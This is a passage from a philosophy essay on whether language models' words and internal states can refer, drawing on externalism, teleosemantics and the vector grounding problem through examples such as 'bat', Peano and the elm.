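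Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, which a person need not be able to put into words. It would be implausible to require speakers to think about conventions whenever they spoke. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. Her intention to talk about the animal consists in the fact that the first concept, not the second, led her to say "bat".

They give several reasons for denying that models have anything similar. A program first divides the text into pieces called tokens, which often don't match words. The model represents each token by a vector, or list of numbers, and "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to equipment. Training adjusts the model only to predict tokens. The same kind of network can also learn from brain scans or protein structures, so they doubt that a model can register that its vectors stand for words.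 When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she thinks of the two places and remembers which train connects them, whereas a model calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks because it concerns only the first step of the calculation. *The Vector Grounding Problem* explains that a language model learns to represent tokens based on their contexts. After the model processes a question about flying mammals, its state at the word "bat" will differ from its state at that word in a conversation about cricket. If one state leads the model to mention wings and the other leads it to mention wickets, the two states play something like the role of Sita's two concepts.

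The division into tokens proves little either. Speech is a nearly continuous stream of sound, and children have to learn where one word ends and the next begins.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a model's states, however they behave, are not concepts because those states are not about animals or sports equipment. But their second premise then depends on whether a model's internal states can be about anything. We can't settle that from the fact that the model predicts tokens, just as we can't work out what a frog's visual states are about from the fact that its ancestors had to reproduce.

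### What it takes to defer

By deferring to other speakers, Luke can refer to Peano without knowing who Peano was. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that deferring itself takes an intention, so it doesn't get around the argument. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, another founder of externalism, who imagined hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding to give it to his pet aardvark. He would have got the name from a community that used it for the emperor, but he would be using it for the aardvark. According to Kripke, someone who learns a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from.

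They recognise cases in which somebody else's intention largely determines what a speaker's words mean. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, without knowing whether it is the animal or the sports equipment, she can later report that someone said so. What she reports depends on what the first speaker meant. But she is still deferring to that speaker, and they think people seldom use ambiguous words this way.

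Mandelkern and Linzen discuss which intentions a speaker might need in order to refer to something. The speaker does not need to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, because Luke refers to Peano even though such an intention would not pick Peano out. A more plausible requirement is that the speaker intends to use the word for whatever its history in the community makes it refer to. Even this intention would have to be implicit, since small children use names successfully without any idea of what a speech community is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention, but warn against holding it to a higher standard than a child.

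The example of an aardvark named Napoleon is good evidence that a new intention can break the connection between a name and its old bearer. It is weaker evidence that keeping the connection requires a separate intention. Most people go on using "Napoleon" for the emperor without ever deciding to, and it may be enough that they haven't started using it for something else. A model that writes about Napoleon's exile hasn't done so either. If a user tells the model that she has named an aardvark Napoleon and asks what Napoleon eats, it will probably talk about termites, so its behaviour at least follows the change of use.

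Suppose a parrot has often heard its owner say "It's raining" and repeats the words on a sunny day. This case is harder than the ants' trail in the sand, because the parrot's sounds come from a community in which they have a meaning. One could say that the parrot has produced a false English sentence, though it has not claimed anything. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the sounds apparently have no meaning, because the parrot has no intention to talk about rain. The first description seems better for some purposes, such as explaining why a visitor might fetch an umbrella, but it attributes very little to the parrot. Similarly, one can say that a model's words refer without attributing much to the model.

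Another of Mandelkern and Linzen's characters, Izzy, has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and lets him send messages with his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it well, and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the familiar falsehood about Peano. Most people would presumably accept that he had joined the community of speakers and could refer to Peano. His case counts against the idea that speakers must have seen or touched anything. But Izzy wants to get out, so he has desires and intentions. Someone who thinks reference requires them can therefore agree that his words refer.

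### Why the outputs are useful

Anyone who argues that models' outputs are meaningless has to explain why millions of people learn things from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer. But the reader takes it to mean the animal, because the answer would be relevant and true only on that reading, and so she learns something.

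Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a related tendency they call "linguistic pareidolia". People perceive a mind behind text that resembles human conversation, just as they see faces in clouds. Freire and colleagues add that this doesn't mean every such perception is mistaken.

The reader's generosity explains how she chooses between interpretations of a model's answers, but not why the one she chooses is so often true. She could interpret ants' trails just as generously without learning any zoology. The difference must come from the text the model learned from and what training retained of it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, because a forester also learns from tree rings, which carry syntactic information without being sentences. The usefulness of a model's answers therefore shows that they correlate with the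 facts, but showing that they have a meaning of their own takes a further argument.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is still meaningful, although the machine that made it has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy, because it preserves what Carson wrote, but they deny that a model preserves meanings in this way. If a community spoke a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and its texts had exactly the same statistics as ours, a model would learn the same weights from them and give the same answers.

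That is probably right, but an externalist would expect it. A child on Twin Earth would learn to use "water" just as a child on Earth does, and the same things would go on in her head, except that her brain would contain XYZ instead of water. Her word would still refer to XYZ rather than water. If a word's meaning depends partly on its history, two speakers, or two models, can be the same inside and mean different things by it.

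The argument from intentions seems stronger for some words than for others. Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." "She" could be Maya, who happened to be wearing the glasses, or Sita, who needed them to see so far, and the history of the word doesn't determine which. Likewise, a boy called Malik may be tall for a five-year-old but not for a human being, and the history of "tall" doesn't determine which comparison is meant. If nothing in a model or its conversation settles such questions, those parts of its sentences may have no definite meaning, but "Napoleon" could still have a reference.

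Similar gaps could arise with "boot", since a model learns from both British and Canadian texts. Mandelkern and Linzen grant that belonging to many speech communities might make much of a model's reference indeterminate. They add that people also belong to more than one, so the difference is one of scale.

### Accounts that do not start from human minds

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that philosophers have built features peculiar to people into their theories of reference, and that we should remove these features before applying the theories to machines. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, their 2021 book proposes that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Most of the information a model has received with the name "Peano" traces back to Peano, even if some of it is false, so the name can refer to him without any intention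 to defer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. What a model has learned about that name may have no dominant source. Or the dominant source may be a famous boxer, in which case a bank's chatbot that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. As with "bat", context may let the model distinguish between people with the same name. But the chatbot receives the customer's details during the conversation, not in training, so the principle would also have to cover later information.

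They also object that most effects don't represent their causes. Rain is the dominant causal source of a puddle, but the puddle isn't about the rain. This objection is more serious because making the causal chain longer or more complicated doesn't answer it.

Cappelen and Dever have since defended a much bolder view. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe and desire things. If they are right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is false. Part of the case for this view is that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, soon stops seeming like a speaker, whereas current models don't. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more consistent performance might only make an illusion more convincing. Explaining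 how a word can refer does not require the bolder view.

Ruth Millikan's theory of language offers a more modest explanation, which Grindrod applies to language models in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). Millikan explains both words and thoughts by what they are for, whereas many philosophers follow Paul Grice in explaining an utterance's meaning by the speaker's state of mind. On her view, a word is a convention that people keep reproducing partly because it serves a function, such as letting one person tell another about rain. It is a convention because a different sound could have served the same function.

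When a model produces the word "rain", it reproduces a word that already has this function, so the word can be about rain even if no thought about rain lies behind it. The ants' trail has no such function because it isn't a copy of anything. A puddle isn't a copy either, so the account also supplies what the appeal to causes lacked. The account doesn't make everything with a function meaningful, because Millikan, as Grindrod explains, takes intentionality to be a particular way of serving a function.

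On this view, the meaning of a model's words is entirely borrowed, but so is the meaning of most human speech. Hardly anyone who says "rain" gave the word its function. The view doesn't explain how a speaker's own thoughts can be about rain, and people and models might still differ in that respect.

### From words to internal states

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes that the history of a word such as "rain" can connect a model's output with what people have used the word for. Whether anything inside the model is about rain is a separate question, which Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière treat in *The Vector Grounding Problem* as a new version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem, with vectors in place of symbols.

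A story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller introduces the difficulty. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both speakers itself. Even if neither speaker notices, the octopus doesn't seem to mean anything by its signals for "coconut", since it has learned only how signals go together.

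Mollo and Millière think that people have used "grounding" for five different things:

- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing in the world that it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with representations of sensation and movement.
- Relational grounding connects it with other words, as "bachelor" is connected with "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the process by which speakers make sure they understand each other.
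- Epistemic grounding connects it with a store of information, such as a medical database.

In their view, only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations with more representations. They allow that words like "and" may be an exception, since the meaning of "and" might consist entirely in how it links sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject even this exception. An electrical circuit can be built to turn on only when both its inputs are on, but it doesn't thereby express the thought that two things are true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that "and" means conjunction only if the sentences it joins already mean something.

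For referential grounding, Mollo and Millière require both an informational link with the world and a history of selection, as teleosemantics does. A model that learns from text has such a link only through the people who wrote the text. They argue that people also depend on others for this link. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have heard or read about it from others, and the model belongs to the same chain of communication.

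*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that "inheritance is not possession". On this view, a model detects patterns in what people have written about the world, and any reference it achieves depends on the connections those people made. Someone who has only read about uranium has at least handled other metals, so she can relate what she reads to some direct experience.

In a 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on other people's reports is a substantial difference. But if someone can refer to a thing with one borrowed word, it is hard to see why she couldn't if all her words were borrowed, as Izzy's are. Experience may well be necessary for understanding what uranium is like, but Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand anything or have minds.

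They find the clearest source of functions in fine-tuning with human feedback. Developers give a model a set of prompts, including factual questions, and collect several answers to each. People rank the answers by norms such as honesty and harmlessness. The developers train a second program to predict these rankings, then adjust the model to produce answers that the program rates highly. If a state survives this process because it helps the model give true answers, it has a function that depends on how the world is, and it misrepresents when it leads to a false answer.

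Like the haulage manager, however, raters who can't check an answer reward agreement with their own opinions. Human feedback is therefore a better source of such functions when raters can check the answers.

Mollo and Millière's more tentative example avoids this difficulty. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the position of the pieces. Researchers have found such states and shown that they affect the model's output. Which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are, not on any rater's opinion.

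The 2026 post describes the required history as one in which carrying the information helped "the system's persistence and/or reproduction". In the examples, though, a state inside the model persists through training because it reduces error. The operator could delete the finished model the next day without changing that history. So this condition differs from the persistence link, which concerns whether the model itself continues.

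Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states may be about things people have no concepts for, because its training differs so much from human learning. In that case, a model's words and its states could be about different things. For example, the hospital camera that learned to respond to flushed children might print "fever". The word would refer to fever because English speakers use it that way, but the state that produced it would track flushed faces.

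### Systems that learn from more than text

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, in part, that models learn from text alone and so have no information about the things words refer to. This does not describe many current systems well, because developers also train models on images and connect them to search engines and other tools. The 2026 post discusses robot systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of the robot's posture and movements. Some of these systems' states remain because they help the robot choose actions that have the right result.

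Even so, Mollo and Millière don't think images or a body are necessary or sufficient for reference. A model that receives pictures might still represent only patterns of pixels. If engineers attach a language model to a robot but a separate program moves the arms, the movement alone doesn't give the language model reference. Mollo and Millière also imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does. A network trained on recordings of millions of lives would have far richer information about the world than a model trained on text. But it would still be learning from other people's encounters with things, and it would need the right history of selection before its states were about those things.

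Keshet is more sceptical about images. He cites evidence that models that combine text with pictures or sound often rely too much on the text and describe things that aren't there, and he concludes that the models' intentionality is still derived. This evidence is a good reason to distrust such a model's descriptions, but a weaker reason to think their meaning is only derived. A nurse who relies too much on a patient's notes and overlooks a rash is still thinking about the patient. On a teleosemantic view, describing an absent object is an error, and a state can only be wrong about something it represents.

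Tools change how a model is connected to particular events. A model that looks up the forecast for Lisbon receives information about today's weather, though still as text that comes from meteorologists and their computers. It is also unclear what has the information. Mollo and Millière ask whether it is the model, the temporary state of the whole arrangement, or a process that extends over many steps. This is much like the earlier question of which thing an operator keeps in existence.

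Feedback no longer has to come from people's opinions. Developers can train a model to write programs by testing each program and rewarding the model if the program passes. People choose the tests, but their beliefs don't determine whether a program passes.

A system can still borrow the meanings of its words. Freestone, in *Semantics in robotics*, considers a robot that finds an ornamental mug in someone's home. Its cameras may show that the mug would hold coffee, but not that the household never drinks from it. To learn this, the robot has to observe what people do with the mug or be told. Freestone thinks labels work the same way, because they depend on human habits that aren't visible in the object. Better cameras would help the robot tell elms from beeches, but it would still have to learn from people which to call "elm".

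A human visitor couldn't tell by looking at the mug either. If borrowing words from a community is a limitation, it affects everyone who speaks a language, whether or not they can see. Sensors and actions may strengthen the case that a system's states are about the world, but they don't change where its vocabulary comes from.

### Referring and having something at stake

Suppose a woman sends a chatbot a photograph of the tree by her gate, and it replies that her elm has a fungal disease and will probably die. If externalists are right, "elm" refers to elms in this reply, as it does when Putnam's speaker uses it. The news matters to the woman, and in Basl and Sandler's sense the disease is bad for the tree. But on the externalist account, the chatbot's word gets its reference from a community of speakers, which doesn't require the chatbot to have a stake in the elm or in anything else.

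If the operator decided to keep only chatbots that identified diseases correctly, this chatbot would acquire a stake in information about elms, because that information would help it to continue, but the word "elm" would still refer to elms.

A great deal can also matter to someone whose words refer to nothing. In the nineteenth century, the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a man called Leborgne, who had lost his speech and could say almost nothing except "tan". Leborgne tried to make himself understood with gestures and got angry when people failed to follow him. He had plenty of intentions, and it mattered to him whether he was in pain. But no community used "tan" for what he wanted to say, so he couldn't borrow a meaning for it.

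A machine could be in a similar position. A robot might find its own fuel and rebuild its own parts, and we can assume for the sake of argument that this gives it something to lose. It might also have a loudspeaker that plays randomly chosen syllables. If the loudspeaker happened to play "I am hungry" as the fuel ran out, the fuel level would matter to the robot, but the sentence would mean no more than the ants' trail in the sand.
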